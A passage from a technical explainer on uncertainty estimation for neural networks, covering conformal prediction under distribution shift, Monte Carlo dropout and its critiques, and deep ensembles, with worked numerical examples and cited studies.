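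To get a guarantee for new cases, the method includes the new question in the fit. For each candidate answer, it adds the question with that candidate's score, fits the thresholds and keeps the candidate if its score is no higher than the fitted threshold. Gibbs and colleagues found a shortcut that avoids a full fit for every candidate. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores vary continuously, coverage within each group satisfies

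1 − α ≤ coverage in the group ≤ 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of cases in the group)

With a 90% target, 1,000 calibration cases and five groups, coverage in a group that makes up 10% of cases is between 90% and 95%. With 20 groups, the upper bound exceeds 100%, so the prediction sets could be much larger than necessary. A randomized version of the method has exactly 90% coverage in every group.

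Conditional coverage means correct coverage under every possible reweighting of the inputs. Gibbs and colleagues require correct coverage only for a class of reweightings that the user chooses. A class with only equal weights gives marginal coverage, and larger classes come closer to conditional coverage. They tested this on predictions of violent crime rates in American communities, with 650 calibration cases. Ordinary conformal intervals reached 90% coverage only on average, while theirs also reached it when they weighted communities by the share of residents in each of four racial groups. The method also estimates how far coverage falls short for features outside the guarantee, and it correctly indicated that coverage would be too low in communities with many older residents.

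*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) proposes another compromise. It treats coverage as a function of the input and controls a norm of a relaxed version of that function, instead of only its average. A norm such as the root mean square penalizes uneven coverage. If everyone has a 10% miss rate, the root mean square of the miss rate is 10%. In the example with groups A and B, the average miss rate is also 10%, but the root mean square is 32%.

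### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

Uneven coverage becomes a bigger problem when the mix of questions changes. In the example of easy and hard questions, if the hard ones increase from 50% to 90% of the total, overall coverage falls from 90.5% to 83.7%. As *Weighted Conformal Clustering* (2026) explains, the new cases tend to have higher scores than the calibration cases, so the old threshold is too low. Separate thresholds for easy and hard questions would have kept coverage at 90%, because the shift changed only how common each group was.

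The most direct check is to label some recent cases and measure coverage on them. If true coverage is still 90%, the measured coverage in a sample of 500 has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. A result of 89% is unremarkable, but 84% suggests a real shift. Without labels, one can train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from recent ones. If it does clearly better than chance, the inputs have shifted. This check can't detect a change in the right answers to the same questions, such as who a country's prime minister is after a new one is elected.

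### Weighting calibration cases by the likelihood ratio

If the inputs shift but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same, the change is called covariate shift. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) how to restore the coverage guarantee by weighting the calibration cases. Each case gets a weight equal to its likelihood ratio:

w(x) = probability density of x among new cases / probability density of x among calibration cases

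Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model that predicts diseases from MRI scans. Half of the calibration scans come from infants and half from adults, but only 5% of the scans the model sees in use come from infants. If scans within each age group haven't changed, an infant's scan has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and an adult's has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. With 500 scans from each group, the calibration weights add up to 1,000. A new adult scan adds 1.9, for the same reason that the ordinary formula uses n + 1. The threshold is the lowest score at which the total weight of all scores up to that point reaches about 902, which is 90% of 1,001.9.

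Unequal weights leave less usable data. A common measure is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is about 550 in this example, so coverage varies roughly as much as it would with 550 unweighted cases. If only 50 of the 1,000 calibration scans had come from adults, the effective sample size would be about 55.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions about the shift:

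- The right answers must relate to the inputs as before, so weighting can't help after an election changes the answer to a question.
- Every kind of new input must have been possible during calibration. *JAWS* (2022) states this condition formally. A topic that could never appear in the calibration data has no finite likelihood ratio.
- The shift must not depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that this fails when a system uses its data to choose the next inputs, and describes a weighting scheme for one such case.
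- The user must know the likelihood ratio or estimate it well.

The last condition is often the hardest to meet. We can estimate the ratio with the classifier that separates old inputs from new ones, because its odds that an input is new are proportional to the ratio. But small errors in the classifier's probabilities can cause large errors in the weights, especially for inputs with many dimensions, such as images or text. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) addresses this problem.

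### Bounding the loss under an unknown shift

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), by Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, drops the assumption that only the inputs change. The user gives each calibration case a weight w_i between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, usually with lower weights for older cases. The new case has a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by the total, including the new case, gives a normalized weight w̃_i. As *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes it, the bound is

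coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i × d(Z, Z^i)

Z is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and Z^i is the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases does not change the distribution of the sequence, so every distance is 0 and the weights cause no loss of coverage. If the cases are independent, d(Z, Z^i) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

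Suppose a user has 500 old cases at a distance of 0.1 from the new case and 500 recent ones at a distance of 0.01 (invented numbers). The recent cases have a weight of 1, and the target coverage is 90%.

| Weight of each old case | Guaranteed coverage | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 86.4% | 599 |
| 0 | 88.0% | 500 |

Giving old cases less weight improves the guarantee but leaves less data, which makes coverage more variable. The distances are unknown in practice, so the bound is a reason to use recent cases but can't guarantee a particular level of coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest either a window of recent cases or weights that shrink by 1% with each step back in time. Those shrinking weights limit the effective sample size to about 200, however long the record is.

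### Adjusting the target after each answer

If labels arrive regularly, the procedure can correct itself without any estimate of the shift. Gibbs and Candès proposed this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The procedure replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working level α(t), which it uses to set the threshold for case t. Once the right answer is known, it updates the level:

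α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss moves the level from 0.1 to 0.091, which makes the next set larger or leaves it unchanged. A hit moves it to 0.101 instead. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level stays steady when one set in ten misses.

Adding up the updates over T cases shows why the long-run miss rate approaches the target:

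average miss rate = α + (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT)

The level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it falls to zero or below, the procedure keeps every candidate, so it can't miss and the level rises again. If it reaches 1, the set is empty, so the procedure must miss and the level falls. Starting from 0.1 with γ = 0.01, the miss rate over the first 1,000 cases is at most 11.1%, even if an adversary chooses the data.

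A larger γ makes the level adjust faster but the sets less stable. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to below zero, and the next set contains every candidate. With γ = 0.01, this takes twelve misses in a row.

This guarantee concerns only the average over the whole stream, so group B could have no coverage at all if group A made up for it. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one, though it holds under large, sudden and unknown shifts. Nguyen and colleagues add that we can expect usefully small sets only when the departure from exchangeability is moderate, as with a slow drift.

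The rule also needs the right answer to every case afterwards, including unflagged ones. If a team checks only flagged answers and counts the rest as hits, each unnoticed error raises the level when it should lower it, so the sets shrink and the team accepts more answers unchecked.

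## Estimating uncertainty with dropout

The usefulness of a conformal threshold depends on the underlying score, and a single network's softmax output is a poor score for inputs far from the training data. Dropout provides many networks without the compute needed to train each one separately. Srivastava and colleagues proposed it in 2014 to reduce overfitting. It switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so that no unit can rely too heavily on another. Normally the network uses all its units after training. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) keeps switching units off at random, so the outputs for the same input vary from run to run, and their spread serves as the uncertainty score. Gal and Ghahramani justified this by arguing that the networks with units switched off approximate draws from a Bayesian posterior.

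### Bayesian neural networks

An ordinary network has a single value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over all possible settings of its weights w. Before any data arrive, this distribution is the prior p(w), often a bell curve around zero for each weight. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior:

p(w | data) = p(data | w) × p(w) / p(data)

Here p(data | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training answers. To predict the answer y to a new input x, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

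p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw

Suppose only three weight settings are possible, all equally likely at first, and they assign probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 to the training data. Their posterior probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If they assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to some answer to a new question, the average prediction, weighted by the posterior, is 0.65. More data would usually concentrate the posterior on fewer settings and reduce the epistemic uncertainty.

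For a real network, p(data) is hard to compute because it is the average of p(data | w) over every possible setting of the weights. Even with only ten candidate values per weight, a network of 1,000 weights has 10^1000 settings, and no formula gives the average. Sampling methods such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can draw from the posterior of a small network, and researchers use them as a reference. But in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only on networks with one or two hidden layers, because they had difficulty ensuring that it converged for larger ones.

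Choosing a prior is also hard because individual weights have no obvious meaning. Even a standard normal prior on every weight gives outputs with a standard deviation of about 1,000 in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units.

### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w). The user picks a family of distributions that are easy to sample from, and an optimizer finds the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

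KL(q ‖ posterior) = average over q of log( q(w) / p(w | data) )

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute it directly, because it contains the unknown posterior. But it differs by only log p(data), which does not depend on q, from this quantity:

−(average over q of log p(data | w)) + KL(q ‖ prior)

Minimizing this second expression therefore minimizes the divergence without computing p(data). Its first term favours weights that fit the training data, and its second term penalizes moving away from the prior. If no member of the family resembles the posterior, the optimizer returns the closest one, which is still a poor approximation.

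### Dropout masks as a distribution over weights

Gal and Ghahramani's argument is that dropout training already does this. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting to zero all the weights that lead out of it. For a layer with weight matrix M and K incoming units, dropout therefore uses a random matrix

W = M × diag(z_1, …, z_K), where each z_j is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

The keep probability p is one minus the dropout rate. The masks z define a distribution q over weight matrices, with up to 2^K matrices per layer. Training adjusts M.

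The variational objective then has two terms to match. The first is the average over q of how badly the network fits the data. Dropout training gives an unbiased estimate of this term by drawing one random mask for each training example and computing the loss. The second term is the divergence of q from the prior. For a bell-shaped prior with variance 1/l², where l is the prior length-scale, this divergence is approximately p l²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of M, plus a constant. It has the same form as weight decay, a common penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights.

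By this argument, training a network with dropout and weight decay fits an approximate posterior. Gal and Ghahramani frame the result in terms of a deep Gaussian process, a layered model that places a distribution directly on functions. They show in the appendix that it also applies to a Bayesian neural network when dropout comes before every weight layer.

### The procedure

1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay.
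2. Run the new input through the network T times with dropout on, drawing new masks each time, to get outputs ŷ_1 to ŷ_T.
3. Use the mean of the outputs as the prediction.
4. For a numerical answer, compute the variance of the outputs and add 1/τ for noise in the data.

predictive variance = (1/T) Σ ŷ_t² − mean² + 1/τ, where τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

N is the number of training examples. The formula for τ, the model precision, comes from matching the prior term to the weight decay.

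Suppose five passes predict that a basketball player played 18, 21, 20, 23 and 18 games. The mean is 20 and the variance is 3.6. With p = 0.9, l = 1, N = 1,000 and λ = 0.001, τ is 0.45 and the noise term, 1/τ, is 2.2, so the total variance is 5.8 and the standard deviation is 2.4 games. Halving l quadruples the noise term. In their regression experiments, Gal and Ghahramani searched for the τ that worked best on validation data and set the weight decay to match. The noise term doesn't matter for ranking answers, because it adds the same amount to the variance of every prediction.

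Deep learning libraries normally switch dropout off at prediction time. If the user forgets to switch it back on, the T outputs for each input are identical, so their spread is zero.

For classification, the user averages the softmax probabilities over the passes and computes the total entropy or the disagreement. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, also describe the variation ratio, the share of passes whose top answer differs from the overall choice. Gal and Ghahramani ran 100 passes on each of twelve progressively rotated images of a handwritten 1. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. In the middle images, the logits of the competing digits overlapped, so a digit could have a softmax probability near 1 in one pass and near 0 in another.

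### Extrapolation and regression results

The best-known demonstration in the 2016 paper uses about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the record and had them predict well beyond it. None of the networks continued the seasonal cycle. With dropout off, a ReLU network confidently predicted a value of 0 (on a normalized scale) at a distant point, which was clearly wrong. MC dropout's prediction there was no better, but the spread of its outputs increased with distance from the data, so the prediction could have been flagged as unreliable. This increase depends partly on the type of unit. With tanh units, which level off at large inputs, the spread stayed bounded.

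They also compared MC dropout with two other approximations to a Bayesian neural network, an earlier variational method and probabilistic backpropagation, on ten regression datasets. MC dropout had the best average log-likelihood (the negative of the score introduced earlier, so higher is better) on all ten. It also had the lowest prediction error, or tied for the lowest, on every dataset except the yacht dataset, where its error was 1.11 against 1.02 for probabilistic backpropagation.

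The margins were often small. On Boston house prices, MC dropout had a log-likelihood of −2.46, compared with −2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation and −2.90 for the variational method. Repeating the experiment with a dropout rate of zero gave −2.59. Part of the gain from dropout came from slightly more accurate predictions. An average log-likelihood doesn't show whether the spread was larger for predictions with larger errors, and flagging unreliable predictions depends on this.

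### A spread that ignores the amount of data

In a 2016 workshop paper, Ian Osband objected to the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. According to Yang and Yee (2023), in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task*, he argued that dropout estimates "risk" and not uncertainty. By risk he meant aleatoric uncertainty. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) later corrected the calculation behind this argument in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

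The problem appears even in a network with a single weight. Software usually divides the values of the units it keeps by the keep probability, so that the average output stays the same. With a trained weight of 2, an input of 1 and a keep probability of 0.9, the output is 2/0.9 = 2.22 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 2 and its variance is 0.9 × 2.22² − 2² = 0.44.

This calculation doesn't use the number of training examples, so the variance is 0.44 whether the network learned its weight from ten examples or ten million. Exact Bayesian inference, with a standard normal prior and a noise variance of 1, would give a variance of 0.09 after ten observations at this input and 0.001 after 1,000.

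If d units share the work equally, the general formula is

standard deviation = mean × √((1 − p) / (d p))

With 100 units the variance falls to 0.0044, but it still does not depend on the amount of data or on how noisy the data are. Observations of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 have the same mean as observations of −8, 2 and 12, so both sets lead to the same trained weights and the same dropout variance.

Osband and colleagues also proved more generally that, for any architecture with a fixed dropout rate and weight decay, training on many copies of a dataset gives the same dropout distribution as training on one copy. The fixed weight decay matters because, as Foong and colleagues point out, Gal's theory requires the weight decay to shrink as the dataset grows. In the single-weight network, however, changing the weight decay scales the mean and the spread together, so their ratio stays the same. Osband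 and colleagues also experimented with a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, and the spread did not shrink as they added data.

### Learning the dropout rate

The natural reply is to let the data determine the dropout rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a defect. With such a rate, the network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and it needs those weights to fit the data. If the rate is part of q, the variational objective has an extra term for each layer:

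−(K / N) × H(r), where H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r)

Here r is the dropout rate. The entropy H(r) is highest at r = 0.5, so this term pushes the rate towards 0.5 and does so more strongly in layers with more units. The fit to the data pushes the rate towards zero. The entropy term is divided by N, so the fit dominates as data accumulate.

Ordinary gradient training can't adjust the dropout rate r, because each mask value is either 0 or 1 and doesn't change smoothly with r. Concrete dropout replaces each mask value with a number that is nearly always close to 0 or 1 but varies smoothly with r. Training can then adjust r, so the user doesn't have to train a separate network for every rate they want to try.

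Gal and colleagues tested the method on data from a straight line with added noise of standard deviation 1, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 with ten data points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. With more data, the epistemic uncertainty shrank and the noise estimate approached its true value. On a road-scene task, in which the network labels every pixel of a photograph, the learned rates improved calibration but raised the overlap with the correct labels only from 67.2% to 67.4%.

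*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, proves that for linear models the best dropout rate tends to zero as the data grow without limit. The approximate posterior then shrinks to a single point, as an exact one would. This answers the claim that the spread can't depend on the amount of data.

With a finite amount of data, the spread can still be wrong. Osband and colleagues note that concrete dropout has no guarantee on its error or on how fast it converges. For one weight and ten observations averaging 2 at x = 1, with a prior variance and noise variance of 1, the thesis formula gives a dropout rate of about one in 80 million. The output then has a standard deviation of 0.0002, compared with 0.30 under the exact posterior. Dropout can only keep the weight or switch it off, and switching it off would ruin the fit, so training pushes the learned rate to nearly zero. A fixed rate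 of 0.1 would overstate the uncertainty in this case.

The thesis also reports mixed results from using the variational objective to choose the dropout rate. In a network with four hidden layers, the objective agreed well with performance on test data when τ was 50. When τ was 10, the objective was better at a rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, although the network without dropout did better on the test data.

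### Whether the dropout distribution resembles a posterior

Learning the dropout rate doesn't change the shape of q. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) showed that the divergence in the original argument is undefined. The posterior of a network with continuous weights gives no probability to any finite set of points, whereas dropout puts all its probability on such a set. The original derivation avoids this problem by replacing each point with a very narrow bell curve or by rounding the weights to a grid. Hron and colleagues showed that both repairs lead to the same limit, which they call the quasi-KL divergence. Dropout training minimizes this quantity, which is well defined but isn't the standard measure of distance from the posterior.

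Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) make a more basic criticism in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* They fitted a model with ten weights to noisy data from a known function of the same form, so the model could represent that function exactly. Dropout can keep or remove each weight, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 possible functions. None was the true function, so the dropout distribution gave it zero probability. Bell-shaped approximations to the posterior all gave it a positive density.

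Zero probability alone is a harsh test, since any finite collection of networks would almost certainly fail it. A more serious problem is where the 1,024 functions lie. Once training has set the ten weights, dropout produces every other candidate by setting some of them to zero, whether or not the data make those values plausible. The exact posterior in this example has a single peak, while dropout's has many, purely because of how dropout works. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that dropout changes the Bayesian model. They interpret it as adding a prior belief that many weights are zero, then drawing the masks from that prior without updating it on the data.

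### Uncertainty between clusters of data

MC dropout can also fail in a way that matters more directly for flagging. If the training data form two separate clusters, a good method should be less certain in the gap between them. Foong and colleagues proved that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no dropout on its inputs, MC dropout can't be much less certain in the gap if it is confident at both clusters.

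The proof is short. Dropout switches the hidden units on and off independently, so the variance of the output is a sum over units:

Var[f(x)] = Σ Var(w_i) × max(0, a_i(x))² + Var(b)

Here w_i is the random weight leading out of unit i, b is the output bias, and a_i(x), the input to the unit, changes linearly with x. Each squared term is zero on one side of a boundary and curves upwards on the other, so the sum is convex. On a line segment, a convex function reaches its maximum at one of the ends. So if the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it is at most 0.1 everywhere between them, however wide the gap. It can still rise beyond the clusters.

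This limit does not apply to deeper networks. With two hidden layers and enough units, some set of weights can produce almost any pattern of means and variances, but training did not find such weights in practice. Experiments compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process, which allows exact inference and is equivalent to an infinitely wide Bayesian network. On a line between two clusters, the standard deviation from MC dropout was often about ten times too small in the gap and somewhat too large at the clusters, and adding layers did not help.

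Foong and colleagues saw the consequences when they used uncertainty to choose which data to label. They started each method with five labelled points from a naval engine dataset and added 50 more, each time choosing the point with the highest variance. The table gives the prediction error afterwards, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

| Method and choice of points | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
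|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, highest variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MC dropout, highest variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MC dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, picking points by MC dropout's variance was much worse than picking them at random. Deeper networks gained little or nothing from using the variance. Foong and colleagues chose this dataset because they had already seen such methods fail on it, so the table shows that severe failure can happen but not how often.

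### A 2025 comparison with exact and sampled posteriors

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) ran a similar check on simulated data. They drew 15, 50 or 150 points from a wavy curve, left out the middle of its range and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared it with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian network whose posterior they sampled directly.

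The 95% intervals from both reference methods widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the MC dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere, at every sample size. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole, but its variance was no higher there than elsewhere. Djupskås and colleagues trained the dropout network on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on 500 so that the two would fit their training data similarly well.

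The predictions depended heavily on the random start. Over 100 starts, the mean squared error averaged 0.384 with a standard deviation of 0.156. Combining dropout networks from different starts produced intervals that did widen in the gap, but this requires training several networks, as a deep ensemble does.

These experiments used small networks, smooth curves and a fixed dropout rate, and the Gaussian process suits smooth curves particularly well. Djupskås and colleagues say more experiments are needed before rejecting the method entirely. Still, the result agrees with the findings on clusters from six years earlier, and it is evidence against treating dropout's spread as epistemic uncertainty without checking it.

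An uncertainty score can catch errors without approximating a posterior. Weiss and Tonella trained classifiers on handwritten digits and tested them on corrupted versions, where a plain network got 76% right. They set thresholds that flagged about 10% of the correct answers on ordinary digits. With most of the scores they tried, more than 95% of the unflagged answers on corrupted digits were correct. Those scores came from MC dropout and several other methods, including plain softmax outputs, so the improvement isn't evidence that dropout offers a special benefit.

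### Choosing the rate, the layers and the number of passes

The dropout rate partly determines the size of the spread. In the single-weight network, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the variance nine times as large with no change in the data. Larger networks can partly compensate during training. In the carbon dioxide experiment, tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had almost the same uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani used rates of 0.05 and 0.005 for networks with 50 hidden units, and 0.5 for their digit classifier. The thesis recommends higher rates for larger models.

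A reasonable way to choose the dropout rate is to try several and compare the log-likelihood on validation data, or to learn the rate and then compare in the same way. Someone who only needs to rank predictions by uncertainty can compare AUROC instead. If the spread serves as the error estimate u(x) in a conformal interval, calibration corrects its scale but can't fix a spread that is equally wide for good and bad predictions.

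Dropout before every weight layer is closest to the theory. If only some layers have dropout, the others have fixed weights, and the spread leaves out any uncertainty about them. However, using dropout in only some layers can save a lot of computation. If only the last layer has it, as in the digit classifier, the user can run the rest of the network once per input and repeat only the final step.

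Applying dropout to the inputs is usually a bad idea when a network has few of them. Foong and colleagues proved that a network with input dropout, whatever its depth, can't have low variance at two points where its predictions differ greatly. When Gal and colleagues used concrete dropout to learn the dropout rates, the rate for the input layer fell to almost zero on all the standard regression datasets they tried.

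The number of passes affects only the sampling error. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots and found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. If the outputs are roughly normal, the standard deviation estimated from T passes has a relative error of about 1/√(2T), which is 22% for ten passes and 7% for 100. Ten passes are therefore enough to distinguish a standard deviation of 1 from one of 3, but not to rank answers whose standard deviations differ by 10%. The passes can run in parallel, so adding more need not increase the delay, although Weiss and Tonella note that devices with limited resources may have to run them one after another.

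## Training a deep ensemble and measuring disagreement

A deep ensemble gets its variety from several networks that share no weights, rather than from random masks on one set of trained weights, as in MC dropout. Researchers had long averaged neural networks to improve accuracy, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to study how well such averages estimate uncertainty. They thought dropout was more plausibly an average over many networks with shared weights than a Bayesian posterior, at least when the dropout rate isn't tuned to the training data. This led them to try an ensemble of networks that don't share weights.

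### The recipe

1. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule, such as negative log-likelihood (log-loss for short), the usual loss for classification.
2. Give M networks of the same design different random starting weights. The default is M = 5.
3. Train each network separately on all the training data, in its own random order.
4. For a new input, average the M predicted distributions with equal weights.

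Suppose five networks give the first of two answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The ensemble's probability is their average, 0.7. The total entropy is 0.88 bits and the average entropy of the members is 0.70 bits, so the disagreement is 0.18 bits. Disagreement among M networks can't exceed log₂ M bits, which is 1 bit for two networks and 2.3 for five, and it tends to grow as members are added. A threshold chosen for one ensemble size therefore doesn't carry over to another.

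When the answer is a number, each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every input, and the loss for a true value y is

log-loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant

A larger variance softens the penalty for a wrong mean, but the first term makes it costly to claim a large variance everywhere. The ensemble's prediction is a mixture of M bell curves, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace with a single bell curve that has the same mean and variance:

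mean = (1/M) Σ μ_m

variance = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − mean)²

The total variance is the average noise variance that the networks predict plus the variance of their means. If five networks predict 18, 21, 20, 23 and 18 games, with variances of 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6, the mean is 20 and the total variance is 5 + 3.6 = 8.6. The MC dropout formula used the same noise term for every input, but here it can differ from one player to the next.

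An ensemble's prediction intervals can be far too narrow if its networks don't learn the noise in the data. A common shortcut skips this by training five networks on squared error alone and using the spread of their predictions as the variance. On a dataset of songs and their release years, 80% intervals computed this way contained only 20% of the true values.

Older ensembles, such as random forests, often train each member on a bootstrap sample, N random draws with replacement from N examples. The chance of never drawing a particular example is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%, so each member trains on only about 63% of the examples. Losing that data makes sense when the members would otherwise all come out the same. Neural networks already differ because their weights start at random values, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the bootstrap made their ensembles worse.

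An ensemble can also use adversarial training, which adds a slightly altered copy of each training example. Every input value in the copy moves by 1% of its range in the direction that increases the loss, and the label stays the same. In experiments, this improved results on handwritten digits at every ensemble size. On house numbers it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew, and on regression datasets it made no significant difference. Adversarial training is therefore an optional step in the recipe.

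### Results on images and regression datasets

On ImageNet, each added network improved the results by less than the one before. Top-1 error is the share of photographs for which the most probable category is wrong, and the Brier score here is a sum over all categories.

| Networks | Top-1 error | Log-loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
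| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

A short formula explains the shrinking gains. If V is the variance between networks from different random starts, added up over the categories, then on average

Brier score of M networks = Brier score of one network − (1 − 1/M) × V

Two networks give half the possible gain, five give 80% and ten give 90%. The change from one network to two implies that V is 0.046. With that value, the formula predicts 0.280 for five networks and 0.276 for ten, which almost exactly match the measured values.

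Averaging the members' probabilities also can't give a worse Brier score or log-loss than the members have on average, because both are convex functions of the probabilities. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to climate forecasts, calls this perhaps the most important property of ensembles. The ensemble can still score worse than its best member.

The regression results are more mixed. On the ten datasets that Gal and Ghahramani had used, ensembles of five had a lower log-loss than MC dropout on eight, but also a higher root mean squared error on eight. On the yacht dataset, the ensemble's log-loss was 1.18 against 1.55 for dropout, and its error was 1.58 against 1.11. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between data splits. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the larger errors to their training loss, which penalizes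 a wrong mean less where the predicted variance is large. Their further results only partly support this. Training on squared error reduced the ensemble's error on the energy dataset from 2.09 to 1.61, but increased it on the yacht dataset to 2.78.

In the test closest to flagging unreliable answers, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and then showed them letters (NotMNIST), for which every possible answer is wrong. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the entropy of its predictions on letters much faster than adding passes did for MC dropout, which still assigned some letters to a digit with near certainty. They then tested both methods on a mixture of digits and letters, keeping only the answers above a confidence threshold. Dropout's accuracy was low even at high thresholds, while the ensemble's was much higher.

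### Why different starts give different functions

Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, so the initial weights largely determine which region of low loss the network ends up in. Networks in different regions can still make the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but leaves every output the same.

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared networks' predictions as well as their weights. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often two of them chose different labels for the same test image. Snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed, while networks trained from different starting weights disagreed much more often. The researchers also sampled new networks around a trained one, using dropout, random steps in weight space and two kinds of Gaussian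 distribution. Some samples were far from the original in weight space but still made similar predictions. For a given accuracy, separately trained networks made more varied predictions than the sampled ones, and the difference grew with harder tasks and stronger networks.

Separate runs also disagreed clearly more on photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in the training data. A measure of disagreement was 0.384 for separate runs, compared with 0.153 for snapshots of one run, 0.155 for random steps and 0.034 for the less varied of the two bell-shaped distributions.

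The order of the training data adds some variety, but Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights matter more. This limits how well one can save compute by training a single network part of the way and then continuing with several copies. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) cites a finding by Frankle and others that, after a point early in training, copies that continue with different data orders stay in the same valley. Averaging their weights in any proportion does not produce a high loss, which is not true of networks trained from separate starts.

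### Whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method non-Bayesian, although averaging several well-fitting networks resembles averaging over a posterior. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is true, and it averages over several only while there is too little data to identify the true one. An ensemble combines models, which can work better than using any one of them when none is true. For example, if the true function lies between two candidates, Bayesian averaging with enough data puts nearly all the weight on the one that fits better, while an ensemble can still average both.

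Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, accept this distinction but argue that deep ensembles fall on the Bayesian side of it. The members all fit the same architecture to the same data, so with enough data they converge on one explanation, as a posterior does. They add that a good approximation to the Bayesian average requires functions that differ, rather than faithful draws from the posterior, because a second network with nearly the same predictions contributes almost nothing.

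In a test on a small regression problem, 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a nearly exact estimate of the uncertainty. An ensemble of 50 networks gave a similar estimate between the clusters of data. A standard variational method was far too confident there, and drawing more samples from it barely helped.

An ensemble can resemble the posterior in such a case, but it does not converge to it in general. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi et al., 2023) treats training as continuous descent on a loss with separate minima and proves that a member's probability of reaching a given minimum equals the share of random starts that lead there. The posterior depends on the prior and on how well the weights fit the data. If 80% of starts lead to a region that has only 30% of the posterior probability, about 80% of the members end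 up there, no matter how many you train.

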